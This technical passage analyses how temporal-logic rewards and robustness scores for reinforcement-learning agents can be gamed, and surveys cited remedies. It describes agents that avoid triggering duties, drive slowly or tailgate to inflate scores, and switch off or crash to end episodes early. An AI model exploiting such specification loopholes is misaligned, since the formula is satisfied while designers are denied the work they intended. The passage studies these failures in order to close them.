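Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) use a similar reward in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*. They give the agent a fixed positive reward when it reaches an accepting set that it still has to visit, and start again once it has visited them all. With a single accepting set, as in the response automaton, this rewards every accepting step. They state that policies with the same probability of satisfying the formula get the same Q-values, so the agent may choose between them arbitrarily.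 The courier's two runs contradict this if the discount is constant and below 1. The values also differ if there is no discount and the runs stop after 100 steps, since the idle courier then collects 100 rewards and the other collects 98. The statement does hold for the courier under an optional setting they describe, in which only the rewarded steps are discounted.

In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) call the version with a constant reward and a constant discount technically flawed because it can fail to maximise satisfaction probability, which they credit earlier work by Hahn and colleagues with demonstrating. A reward that does maximise satisfaction probability can still favour avoiding the trigger.

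### Two discount factors

The scheme that many later papers adopted comes from Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It pays 1 − γ_B on each accepting step and nothing on the others. Everything after an accepting step is discounted by γ_B, and everything after any other step by a second factor, γ, which is much closer to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that γ gets there faster:

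$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0$$

The idle courier earns exactly 1 for any choice of factors. The courier that carries one parcel earns

$$(1-\gamma_B) + \gamma_B\,\gamma^2 = 1 - \gamma_B(1-\gamma^2)$$

which is always slightly less. In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, and with these values the difference is about 0.00002. A learner would struggle to detect that.

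The difference grows if the courier keeps working. Suppose that each delivery takes n steps, with one free step between deliveries. The return V then satisfies V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ V, which gives

$$V = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n} \approx \frac{1}{1+n\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}$$

With the published values, the ratio in the denominator is 0.001. A courier that takes 2 steps per delivery gets a return of 0.998, one that takes 100 steps gets 0.91, and one that takes 1,000 steps gets 0.50. All three satisfy the formula with certainty, and so does the idle courier, whose return is 1. At 100 steps per delivery, a perfectly reliable courier gets about the same return as one that fails 9% of the time.

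The formula also shows why there are two discount factors. If γ and γ_B were equal, then as they approached 1 the return would approach 1/(n + 1), the fraction of steps on which the courier owes nothing. A single discount factor would therefore never remove the preference for idleness, however close to 1 it was set. Separating the two factors makes that preference shrink towards zero.

The idle courier's advantage doesn't disappear at any setting a learner can use. A lemma in the same paper shows that replacing the opening of a path with non-accepting states never raises its return, and that no return exceeds 1. The idle courier already gets a return of 1, and a single pending step puts any other courier below that. This is consistent with the main guarantee, that above some threshold for γ the optimal policy also maximizes the probability of satisfaction, because idling maximizes it too.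 The threshold is also hard to find because, as Jothimurugan and colleagues note, the right discount depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

### Eventual discounting restores the tie

Voloshin and colleagues remove the cost of pending steps altogether. Under their eventual discounting, the agent gets 1 for each accepting step, and the discount applies only after accepting steps. The reward for the j-th accepting visit, counting from zero, is therefore γʲ however long the agent took to get there. Every trace that satisfies the formula has infinitely many such visits, so it earns

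$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The tie is exact, for any γ below 1. The table compares the three rewards on the courier's possible behaviours.

| Behaviour | Satisfies the formula? | Constant discount, 0.9 | Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 | Eventual discounting, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never picks anything up | yes | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Carries one parcel, pending for two steps | yes | 8.29 | 0.99998 | 10 |
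| Carries parcels forever, two steps each | yes | 3.69 | 0.998 | 10 |
| Picks up at step 1 and never delivers | no | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Idles for fifty steps, then picks up and never delivers | no | 9.95 | 0.39 | 9.95 |

The last row shows a weakness that eventual discounting shares with the simplest reward. The automaton is in the same accepting state whether the courier has just finished a delivery or has done nothing all day, so waiting builds up credit as fast as possible. The guarantee that Voloshin and colleagues prove reflects this. If the agent optimises the discounted reward, it loses at most

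$$2\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)\cdot \sup_\pi O_\pi$$

in satisfaction probability, where O_π is the average number of accepting visits on the traces of policy π that fail. A courier that waits a long time before losing a parcel makes this number large, and γ then has to be very close to 1 for the bound to mean anything.

Removing the penalty for pending steps also removes the incentive to finish. Suppose the courier is holding a parcel and can either deliver it now or walk around the corridor first. Under eventual discounting, both choices have the same value as long as it delivers afterwards. An agent that chooses only by these values could take the detour every time and never deliver. With two discount factors below 1, the detour has a slightly lower value, so the courier has a reason to deliver. But the same small penalty for each pending step also gives it a reason not to pick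 up the parcel.

The Bellman equation, which defines a state's value through its reward and the value of the next state, can cause a related problem. If the parcel falls down a lift shaft, the delivery stays pending forever. With no reward and no discount there, the equation reduces to the value of this situation being equal to itself, so any number solves it. In a three-state example from Xuan and colleagues, the accepting state has value 1 and the dead end can have any value. If that value happens to be 2, the agent heads for the dead end. They prove that the equation has only the correct solution if the value is set to 0 in every region that the agent can't leave and where it never reaches an accepting state. Initial estimates that are too high could therefore lead a courier to pick up parcels and lose them, rather than avoid picking them up.

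Training on finite runs can bring back the preference for idleness. Voloshin and colleagues collect experience in runs of T steps, and the policy-gradient version of their method, which adjusts the policy directly according to the rewards that followed each action, adds up rewards only as far as step T. With T = 100 and γ = 0.99, a courier with nothing pending on any step receives a total reward of 63.4, while one with a parcel pending on half the steps receives 39.5. On infinite runs, each would receive 100. Q-learning can avoid this problem because its update includes an estimate of the rewards after step T.

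### Why early success may favour avoidance

Under a sparse acceptance reward, the idle courier and the working one score the same. But an untrained courier earns its first rewards more easily by staying out of the mail room, so most of its early successes could come from staying out, and training may steer it towards avoidance.

Suppose an untrained courier moves at random. It happens to pick up a parcel in 30% of episodes, and in 5% of those it also happens to deliver the parcel before time runs out. Ignoring collisions, the fraction of episodes that earn the reward is

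$$0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.715$$

Episodes without a pickup account for 0.70 of the 0.715 success rate, so no duty arose in about 98% of the successes. Based on these episodes, staying out of the mail room appears to be worth 1 and going in 0.05.

If the formula also includes an unconditional goal, few episodes succeed at first, but the reward can still favour those that avoid the trigger. In FrozenLake, random episodes that reach the goal earn the reward if they avoided the square labelled act, while those that crossed it earn the reward only if they also visited reset.

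This explanation is a hypothesis. Bacchiani found that sparse acceptance made avoidance of the trigger more common in FrozenLake, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but he did not examine whether early successes were the cause. A simple test would record how each training run earned its first few rewards and check whether this predicts its final behaviour. A stronger test would start some training episodes with the duty already pending, to give the agent practice at meeting it. If early success is the cause, agents trained this way should avoid the trigger less often, and avoidance should also become less common as the duty becomes easier to meet by accident. If half of the random pickups in the courier example led to a delivery, 18% of the successes would include a delivery, up from 2%.

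Voloshin and colleagues' technique for sparse rewards might also help here. The designer knows the automaton completely, so after each real step the learner can work out what would have happened from every other automaton state and store those imagined experiences with the real one. An agent that crosses the reset square without having triggered anything would then learn that this square clears a pending duty. The courier would benefit less. It can't deliver a parcel it isn't carrying, so a run without a pickup contains no deliveries to learn from, whichever automaton state the learner imagines. Voloshin and colleagues tested whether the technique speeds up learning but did not examine avoidance.

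### Who controls the trigger?

These rewards favor avoidance only when the agent can prevent the trigger. If the environment controls the trigger, the same reward can encourage an arbiter to grant requests quickly, even though the formula sets no deadline. Suppose the first request arrives at step 1. With a reward of 1 per accepting step and a discount of 0.9, an agent that leaves the request pending for two steps earns 8.29, one that leaves it pending for five steps earns 6.31, and one that never answers earns 1. For sparse acceptance, if every episode contains a request, the agent can succeed only by granting it, so the early successes without a duty also disappear.

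A designer can make conditional duties unavoidable by starting the agent where one applies and having each duty lead to another. In a test case used by Bozkurt and colleagues, a nursery robot must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger. Its formula contains one prohibition and five conditional clauses, so a robot that started on an unmarked square could satisfy it by avoiding the baby, the charger, the adult and the danger zone. But every episode starts at the charger, and one clause requires the robot to visit the baby after charging. Once it leaves the baby asleep, it must return to the charger and then visit the baby again.

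The trigger can also occur by chance. When the robot is next to the baby, it has only one available action, and with probability 0.1 the robot bumps into the wall and wakes the baby, which creates a duty to notify the adult. The robot can avoid this risk only by failing to visit the baby.

The formulas that Bacchiani audits include triggers the agent controls, triggers it doesn't, and some in between. In a version of the Taxi task, the taxi must visit a maintenance location if a warning occurs, but its route determines whether the warning ever occurs, and all the trained policies avoided it. In another task, the rule applies whenever a supervisor is absent, which the agent doesn't control. In a third, the agent must get away again after coming near a moving enemy, and whether it comes near depends on how both of them move. A designer would probably want the agent to avoid the trigger in that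 task.

Shared control is harder to judge when the trigger is a request for work. Suppose people in the building call the courier when they see it, so that it gets fewer calls if it waits in the basement. If calls arrive at a rate λ per free step and each takes k steps to serve, then under the two-discount reward the courier earns approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda k\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}$$

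Only the product λk matters, so halving the number of calls raises the reward by as much as serving each call twice as fast.

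## Do graded satisfaction scores reward staying far from the trigger?

The standard score for signal temporal logic (STL) rewards staying far from the trigger when the agent controls whether the trigger occurs. The score grows with distance from the trigger, so an agent that already avoids it can raise its score by retreating further. An automaton reward can also favour an agent that never has an obligation pending, but the reward doesn't depend on how far the agent stays from the trigger.

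### How the score works

STL describes real-valued signals, such as speeds and temperatures. Its basic statements are thresholds like speed > 100, and its operators can have time limits, so F[0,5] means "within five time units". The score, called robustness, is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails, and its size is the margin by which it does so. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, give the example of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. A run that peaks 0.048 below the limit scores +0.048, and one that overshoots it by 0.198 scores −0.198.

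A program computes the score from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬a | minus the score of a |
| a ∧ b | the smaller of the two scores |
| a ∨ b | the larger of the two scores |
| G a | the lowest score of a from now on |
| F a | the highest score of a from now on |

An implication a → b is the same as ¬a ∨ b, so its score is

$$\rho(a \to b) = \max\big(-\rho(a),\ \rho(b)\big)$$

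An agent can score well either by staying far from the trigger or by meeting the response by a wide margin, because only the larger margin counts.

Engineers use robustness scores because a true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close a signal came to violating the formula. *Specification guided testing and verification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fainekos, 2017) shows two signals that satisfy the same response formula, one with a score of 5 and the other with 0.5. It also gives a guarantee that a disturbance smaller than the score can't change the verdict. This is useful to somebody worried about sensor noise, but the score measures how hard the formula would be to violate, not how well the machine does its job.

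### A slow car and a fast one

Suppose that whenever a car's speed exceeds 100 km/h, the gap to the next car must later exceed 30 m:

G(speed > 100 → F gap > 30)

The table shows five cars, each driving at a constant speed. The cars that open a gap keep it for the rest of the run.

| Speed (km/h) | Largest gap (m) | Minus the trigger's score | Response's score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
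| 0 | 2 | 100 | −28 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 | −28 | 80 |
| 105 | 35 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 105 | 110 | −5 | 80 | 80 |
| 105 | 20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

The car at 20 km/h tailgates for the whole run and scores 80, while the car that drives at 105 km/h and opens a gap of 35 m scores 5. Below the threshold, a tailgating car gains one point for every km/h it slows down, up to 100 when it stops. The fast car would need a gap of 110 m to match the car at 20 km/h, and 130 m to match a stopped car.

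In the last row, the learner is still failing. If it slows from 105 to 104 km/h, its score rises from −5 to −4. If it widens its largest gap from 20 to 21 m, the score stays at −5. A learner that follows small improvements will therefore brake. Yamaguchi and colleagues observe the same effect in a rule for requests and grants, where the easiest way to remove a violation is to lower the request signal until the rule holds vacuously. From a different starting point, the learner may widen the gap instead. For example, a car at 115 km/h with a largest gap of 28 m scores −2 and improves its score by widening the gap.

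The two margins also have different units, kilometres per hour for the 80 and metres for the 5, but the implication rule compares them as plain numbers. If we convert the speeds to metres per second and the gaps to centimetres, the car at 20 km/h scores about 22 and the fast car scores 500, although both cars drove exactly as before. Dividing each signal by its threshold removes the units and puts the slow car ahead again, by 0.8 to 0.17, but the designer could equally have divided by some other number.

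*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) lists scale-invariance among the desired properties of a robustness score, meaning that multiplying all the terms by the same number multiplies the result by that number. This doesn't solve the problem of units, because converting km/h to m/s changes only one of the terms.

Logically equivalent formulas can also have different scores, as Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*. We could rewrite the car's rule as "at every step, either the speed exceeds 100 and the gap later exceeds 30, or the speed does not exceed 100". A car at exactly 100 km/h that opens a gap of 35 m scores 5 under the original wording and 0 under the new one. If a learner speeds up gradually under the new wording, its score dips at the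 threshold, even if it always keeps its distance.

### Other clauses can cap the gain

A conjunction takes the lowest score among its clauses, so another clause can limit the benefit of staying far from the trigger. Suppose the car must also stay above 15 km/h. The car at 20 km/h now scores 5, the same as the fast car with the 35 m gap. But a tailgater scores at most 42.5, at 57.5 km/h, so a car can still score higher by staying far enough from the trigger.

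Varnai and Dimarogonas call a related effect the shadowing problem. If one clause has the lowest score, improvements in the others are invisible, which makes it harder for a learner to find its way to a solution. One remedy they examine, from earlier work, replaces the minimum with a kind of average. For two positive scores x and y, it gives

$$\sqrt{(1+x)(1+y)}-1$$

If two clauses each score 5, taking the minimum and averaging both give 5. If they score 5 and 80, the minimum is still 5, but the averaging method gives about 21. If the 80 comes from staying far from a trigger, averaging, the remedy for shadowing, again rewards that distance.

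### Detecting runs that never reached the trigger

A high score doesn't show whether the trigger occurred, so an engineer has to check that separately. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos define vacuity for a single recorded signal in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016). They mutate a response formula into the statement that its trigger never occurs, and call a signal vacuous if it satisfies the mutation. For G[0,5](request → F[0,10] grant), the mutation is G[0,5] ¬request.

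The time window in the mutation is the period in which the trigger can affect the formula. A request at time 7 falls outside this window, so a signal with no other request satisfies the formula vacuously. When a trigger is nested inside several operators, the program adds up their time bounds, so in G[1,2](a → G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d)), the event c matters only between times 5 and 8.

They also consider applying the full replacement test to a single signal, and state a theorem that every signal satisfying a formula containing "or" also satisfies one of its stricter versions. The theorem is too strong, since the courier that delivers one parcel and then stops satisfies neither stricter version of its response formula. But a signal with a steady stream of grants does satisfy one, and a test engineer may still find that signal useful if it contains requests. Checking only the trigger avoids flagging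 such signals.

Dokhanchi and colleagues tried the check on a standard simulation of an automatic transmission. They used a search tool, S-TaLiRo, to look for inputs that would make the system violate four requirements during 30-second runs.

| Requirement | Trigger | Vacuous runs |
|---|---|---|
| No shift from gear two to gear one and back within 2.5 s | a shift from two to one | 1,989 of 2,000 |
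| No shift out of gear one within 2.5 s of entering it | a shift into gear one | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500, vehicle speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 s | engine speed never exceeds 4,500 | 97 of 307 |
| Vehicle speed reaches 80 within 10 s, and engine speed stays at or below 4,500 from then on | vehicle speed reaches 80 | 1,996 of 2,000 |

In three of the four cases, more than 99% of the runs never reached the trigger. The tool was searching for violations, and avoiding the triggers would not have helped it find any, but it still rarely reached them. An engineer who saw no violation of the first requirement in 2,000 runs would have had only 11 runs that tested it.

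The fourth requirement has a separate fault. It is worded with "and", but its formula, F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] engine ≤ 4500), uses an implication, so it holds if the vehicle is slower than 80 at any moment in the first ten seconds. This mistake is easy to make. In a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, a respondent with a background in formal logic made it when specifying that a car would go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds, and the resulting formula was true of every possible car.

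Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a check that also measures how vacuous a pass is. The engineer marks each signal as an input or an output, and the tool computes a score for each side. In their example, whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. If the request signal peaks at 2, the ordinary robustness is +1. The output score is infinite because no change to the grants could break the rule, and the input score is +1 because the request could rise by almost 1 before a grant was required. When the request does reach 3 and the system grants it in time, the input score is 0. These scores are useful for setting vacuous runs aside. As a reward, the output score would be worse than ordinary robustness, because an agent that could suppress its own requests would receive an infinite reward for doing so.

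### The mirror problem in testing

A tester looking for violations tries to lower the score that the learner tries to raise. In falsification, as Eddeland and colleagues describe it, an optimizer proposes inputs, a simulator runs the system on them, and the optimizer uses the resulting robustness to propose inputs that should score lower. The search ends when a score falls below zero. For the car, this requires a speed above 100 km/h and no later gap above 30 m, so the optimizer must find inputs that reach the trigger before it can find a violation.

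The score sometimes leads toward the trigger. For a car tailgating at 20 km/h, each extra km/h lowers the robustness by one. But if the slow car has a gap of 200 m, the response scores 170 and sets the robustness regardless of speed, so accelerating changes nothing until the gap has shrunk to 110 m. A trigger such as a gear change gives no slope if it is scored only as true or false. Fainekos scores gears with a pair of numbers. The first counts the mode changes separating the run from the forbidden gear, and the second measures a distance in the continuous variables.

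Another approach is to reach the trigger first, then look for a failed response. Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest picking out the runs that reached the trigger and using them to initialize the tester, so that every new run satisfies the trigger. The initial search is also a falsification problem, because a run that reaches the trigger violates G ¬trigger. *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) applied vacuity checking to the search itself for request-response formulas.

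*Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) extends the idea to longer chains of conditions. In its example, a violation occurs only if a counter keeps rising without a reset. The search scores the final requirement together with a separate statement for each earlier moment at which the counter might have reset, so it can detect progress long before the violation.

Starting training episodes with a duty already in force, as in the nursery robot's task, also works with robustness scores. G takes the lowest score over all steps, including the first, so a car that starts an episode at 105 km/h can satisfy the formula only by opening the gap.

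### Do current learning methods remove the incentive?

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a growing body of work that uses robustness as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the agent controls the trigger, this reward fully preserves the incentive to stay far from it. Averaging over runs can also let a few very high scores outweigh frequent violations, which they give as a reason not to maximize expected robustness. For example, a car that stays at 20 km/h on one run in ten and scores −3 on the other nine averages 5.3, which is higher than the average for the car that always opens a gap of 35 m.

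Varnai and Dimarogonas use a learning algorithm that penalizes only negative robustness, which removes the bonus for staying far below the threshold. All cars that satisfy the formula then score equally, so a separate cost, such as fuel, can still favour staying below the threshold, as it did for the parked courier.

In August 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues published reward machines that weaken the incentive to stay far from the trigger but don't remove it. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock and keep a list of pending duties and how long each has waited. The machine treats a value near a threshold as uncertain and spreads probability over the automaton's states accordingly. The reward at each step is a constant times the total probability in accepting states.

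In the paper's worked example, an agent must stay between positions 3 and 5 or, if it leaves (the trigger), return within one time unit. The reward is 0.1 when no return is pending. At position 3.1, the machine assigns a probability of 0.4 to the agent having left, and the reward falls to 0.08. Once the agent is more than half a unit inside the edge, this probability is zero, so moving further in does not raise the reward. With a similar cut-off one unit below the car's speed threshold, driving at 20 km/h would get the same reward as driving at 99 km/h.

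As with the automaton rewards for LTL, however, a pending duty lowers the agent's return even if the agent meets it on time. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty, but a policy reaches that maximum only if it gets the full reward at every step. Suppose an agent triggers one duty at step 1 and meets it ten steps later. While the duty is pending, half the probability is outside the accepting states. With a reward of 0.01 per step and a discount of 0.99, the agent's return is about 0.95, compared with 1 for an agent that never triggers a duty. The theory uses the two discount factors of the earlier LTL scheme, but for simplicity the experiments used 0.99 for both.

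Those experiments could not show whether agents avoid triggers. In five simulated control tasks, the agent had to move a cart, arm or hand past position 3 and later past −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The full version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target. Since the formula required both visits, no agent could satisfy it without triggering this duty to return. If the visits had been optional, an agent that stayed at the centre would have satisfied the two remaining clauses and collected the full return. Agents trained with reward machines reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates on the full version, while agents rewarded with robustness did much worse than on the version without the duty to return. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of learning time limits from past observations.

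## Can an agent satisfy a formula by ending the episode early?

An agent can satisfy some formulas by ending the episode early if it has some control over the ending and the formula covers only the steps that took place. For example, G ¬collision holds on every run that stops before the first collision. Graded scores have the same weakness. The robustness of G ¬collision is the lowest score at any step of the run, so leaving out later steps can raise it but not lower it.

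Ending an episode early matters most in tasks where doing nothing violates the formula. In pole balancing, an idle agent violates G up (the pole is always upright) because the pole falls, but an agent that ends the episode while the pole is still upright satisfies it.

### What changes at the last step

LTLf applies to finite traces with at least one step, and it has two versions of "next". As Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, define them, the strong next, X p, requires that there is a next step and that p holds there. The weak next, N p, requires p at the next step only if there is one. On an infinite trace the two mean the same, because there is always a next step. On a finite trace they differ at the end:

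| Formula | At the last step |
|---|---|
| X p (strong next) | false, whatever p is |
| N p (weak next) | true, whatever p is |
| G p | true if p holds at that step |
| F p | true if p holds at that step |

The formula N false, usually abbreviated "last", is true only at the last step, so a formula in LTLf can refer to the end of a run.

G and F are equivalent at the last step of a finite trace, which changes the meaning of formulas that combine them. On an infinite trace, G F deliver requires infinitely many deliveries. On a finite trace, it requires a delivery at or after every step, including the last, so it holds exactly when the run ends on a delivery. F G up, the formula for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there, likewise holds exactly when the pendulum is up at the last step. A pendulum that swings straight through the top satisfies it if the run ends at that moment.

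### Which clauses get easier?

The effect of an early end depends on the clause:

| Clause | If the run ends early |
|---|---|
| G ¬collision | Easier, because there are fewer steps on which to collide |
| G(pickup → F deliver) | Holds if the run ends before any pickup or after the delivery, and fails if it ends in between |
| G(low → N charge) | The duty to charge lapses if the run ends on the low-battery step |
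| G(low → X charge) | Fails if the run ends on the low-battery step |
| F done | Harder, because there are fewer steps on which to finish |

The two charging clauses differ only in whether they use strong or weak next. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, use the strong version for a delivery agent that must charge immediately after its battery runs low. They point out that if the battery is low at the last step, the trace violates the formula whatever else happened. With the weak version, an agent could satisfy the clause without charging by shutting down as soon as the battery ran low.

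*Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) uses an even more lenient reading of finite traces, a weak semantics under which every finite prefix of an infinite trace that satisfies a property also satisfies it. A run that stops between a pickup and its delivery then passes, because the delivery could still have followed. This is a fair way to judge a component that something else may halt, but an agent that decides when to halt can escape any requirement it has not already violated by stopping early.

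For prohibitions, the benefit of stopping is easy to calculate. Suppose that the courier has an independent 1% risk of a collision at every step, wherever it is. The probability that a run of n steps contains no collision is

$$\Pr(\text{no collision in } n \text{ steps}) = 0.99^n$$

The table compares this with a goal that has a 1% chance of being reached at each step.

| Steps in the run | G ¬collision holds | F done holds |
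|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

A courier that stands in a busy corridor for 100 steps therefore scores 0.37 on the prohibition, and one that switches itself off after a single step scores 0.99. Discounting adds to the incentive to end the run early. If the reward comes at the end of the run and the learner discounts it by a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward after 100 steps is worth 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, even in a building with no collisions. A reward for every accepting step instead favours a long idle run over a short one, because an agent that ends the run gives up all the later rewards.

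Ending an episode early can also be reasonable. Suppose the formula is F done ∧ G ¬collision, and each step has a 1% chance of finishing the task and an independent 1% chance of a collision. If every episode has the same length, the agent succeeds at most about 25% of the time, with episodes of 69 steps. If the agent can end the episode as soon as it finishes the task, it succeeds about 50% of the time, because it no longer risks a collision afterward.

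### Who decides when the run ends?

Every episode in Bacchiani's experiments lasts for the same number of steps, so his agents could not end one early. But a policy can still depend on the time and exploit the final step. Under G(low → N charge), an agent loses nothing if its battery runs low on that step.

With the strong next, the end of the run can instead turn harmless behaviour into a violation. One clause in Bacchiani's water-tank specification is

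$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \to (X X\,\text{closed} \wedge X X X\,\text{closed})\big)$$

which requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. If the valve closes at either of the last two steps, the formula fails, even if the controller would have kept it closed.

In LTLf synthesis, the agent usually has some control over when the episode ends. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, give it an output called "end", which it must produce exactly once. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, require a stop action and evaluate only the trace before it. An agent with a stop action can use every kind of early ending listed in the first table of clauses.

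Under another common definition, the controller has no stop action and runs forever, and it wins if every run has a finite prefix that satisfies the formula. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, describe it as a game that stops at the first accepting state of the formula's automaton. This definition makes prohibitions even easier to satisfy. A controller for G ¬collision wins after one step without a collision, although the machine keeps running and may collide at the second step.

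In *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that checking an LTLf formula is exponentially harder for controllers that never stop, so they recommend building controllers that terminate. Termination also means that the formula covers everything the controller did, whereas checking only a finite prefix ignores whatever comes after it.

An early end can even defeat an unconditional goal if the goal depends on assumptions about the environment. Camacho and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot must eventually have both the living room and the bedroom clean, and it must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. The cat is always in exactly one of the two rooms. Since she could stay in a dirty room forever, the designer adds the assumption that she eventually leaves each room:

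$$F\,\neg\text{cat in bedroom} \;\wedge\; F\,\neg\text{cat in living room}$$

The specification says that the vacuum cleaner meets its goals if the assumptions hold. The vacuum cleaner can now satisfy it by ending the run at the first step. The cat is in one of the rooms at that step and has no time to leave, so the assumption is false. The implication is therefore true, even though both rooms are still dirty. The vacuum cleaner makes the assumption fail just by switching off, whereas the blocking robot in the maze did so by standing in the obstacle's way.

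An agent without a stop action may still be able to end the episode by reaching a terminal state. If the courier's labels cover only collisions with people, a courier that crashes down the stairs at the second time step, ending the episode, satisfies both clauses of its formula. This works whenever the agent can reach a terminal state whose labels violate no clause.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis et al., 2022) studies episodes that an outside observer can end, as when a person stops a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. The agent can influence this ending only through how it drives. In principle, an objective made up of prohibitions could reward the car for driving badly enough to be stopped, if no label records the discomfort.

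Many training programs end an episode once they know whether the agent has succeeded. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) ends an episode when the agent satisfies or falsifies the formula, reaches a terminal state, or hits a maximum length. No finite run can confirm "never enter the lake", so the agent gets the reward for that formula if it has not entered the lake by the end of the episode. If the agent can only wait for the maximum length, it can't use this rule to get the reward early. But if the rule also applies when a terminal state ends the episode sooner, the quickest way to get the reward is to reach that state.

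*Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022) gives an agent a bonus of 1 once an instruction can no longer fail. Once the instruction can no longer be satisfied, the agent gets a penalty of 1 and the episode ends. The agent can't collect the bonus for a prohibition early, because a later step could always violate it. A loop that stopped at the first accepting state of an LTLf automaton would give the agent its reward too soon, because the automaton for G ¬collision is accepting after one safe step.

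A formula can hold on the run so far without holding on every possible continuation. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-valued logic based on this distinction. A finite run satisfies a formula if every infinite continuation would satisfy it, violates it if none would, and is "unknown" otherwise. A courier that switches off before its first pickup gets "unknown" on both of its clauses. So does a courier that has delivered every parcel safely, because it could still collide with somebody later. Rewarding only definite satisfaction would therefore remove the benefit of stopping early, but no courier would ever receive the reward.

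### Can the designer close the loophole?

Four common remedies change either the trace or the formula. The table applies them to three ways the courier could use a stop action.

| Remedy | Switch off at once to avoid collisions | Switch off to escape G(low → N charge) | End on a delivery to satisfy G F deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill every run up to a fixed length with empty steps | still works | fails | fails |
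| Require an empty mail room at the last step | works only if the mail room is empty | works only if the mail room is empty | works only if the mail room is empty |
| Use X instead of N | still works | fails | still works |
| Continue the trace forever in a state labelled "off" | still works unless a clause restricts "off" | fails | fails |

Padding makes all traces equally long, but stopping early still reduces the courier robot's risk of collision. If the robot switches off after one step and the program adds 99 empty steps, it still scores 0.99 on G ¬collision because it cannot collide during the padding. To remove this advantage, the designer also has to take away the stop action, so that the robot spends all 100 steps in the building. The result also depends on how the padding is labeled. If the program repeats the labels of the last real step instead of adding empty steps, a run that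 stops on a delivery will appear to contain deliveries right up to the horizon, and G F deliver holds again.

**A clause about the end** can require that the work is finished:

$$G(\text{last} \to \text{mail room empty})$$

Every finite trace has a last step, so the agent can't avoid this trigger. Camacho and colleagues use the same idea to write planning problems in LTLf, where the goal must hold at the final step. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), which adds temporal-logic rewards to an existing learning agent, similarly uses a proposition that lets a formula give its reward only at the end of the episode. For the courier, the clause improves on F deliver because it is true on a day without post. But the designer needs a label for the state of the mail room, which the original specification lacked. Over infinite traces, "end" may never happen, so the agent can satisfy G(end →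 mail room empty) by running forever. To prevent this, the designer must also add F end.

The strong next operator prevents an agent from escaping an obligation by ending the episode, but it also fails some runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. One of Bacchiani's tasks has the clause G(bomb_streak_3 → X ¬bomb_contact), which requires the agent to be away from the bomb on the step after a dangerous streak. If the streak ends on the last step, the clause fails because there is no next step, even though no further contact occurs.

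In an assumption about the environment, the strong next has the opposite effect and lets the agent satisfy its specification by ending the run early. Suppose the designer writes the assumption that a light, once on, stays on as G(light → X light). If the light is on at the first step and the agent ends the run there, the assumption is false because there is no next step, so the agent has satisfied its specification. Replacing X with N keeps the assumption true. Camacho and colleagues prove that this replacement works for assumptions in the safety fragment, which say that something always holds. The replacement doesn't help with the cat, because "eventually leaves" contains no next operator.

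Their solution for the cat is to read the assumption and the goal over different traces. The assumption covers the infinite trace, which includes what the cat would have done after the robot stopped, while the goal covers only the robot's finite run. Ending at once no longer works, because the cat may leave later and the rooms are still dirty. The robot has to vacuum the free room, wait for the cat to move, vacuum the other room and then stop. No fixed limit on the length of the run is enough, since the cat can always stay one step longer. By contrast, if an ordinary LTLf specification has a controller, it has one that finishes within a bounded number of steps.

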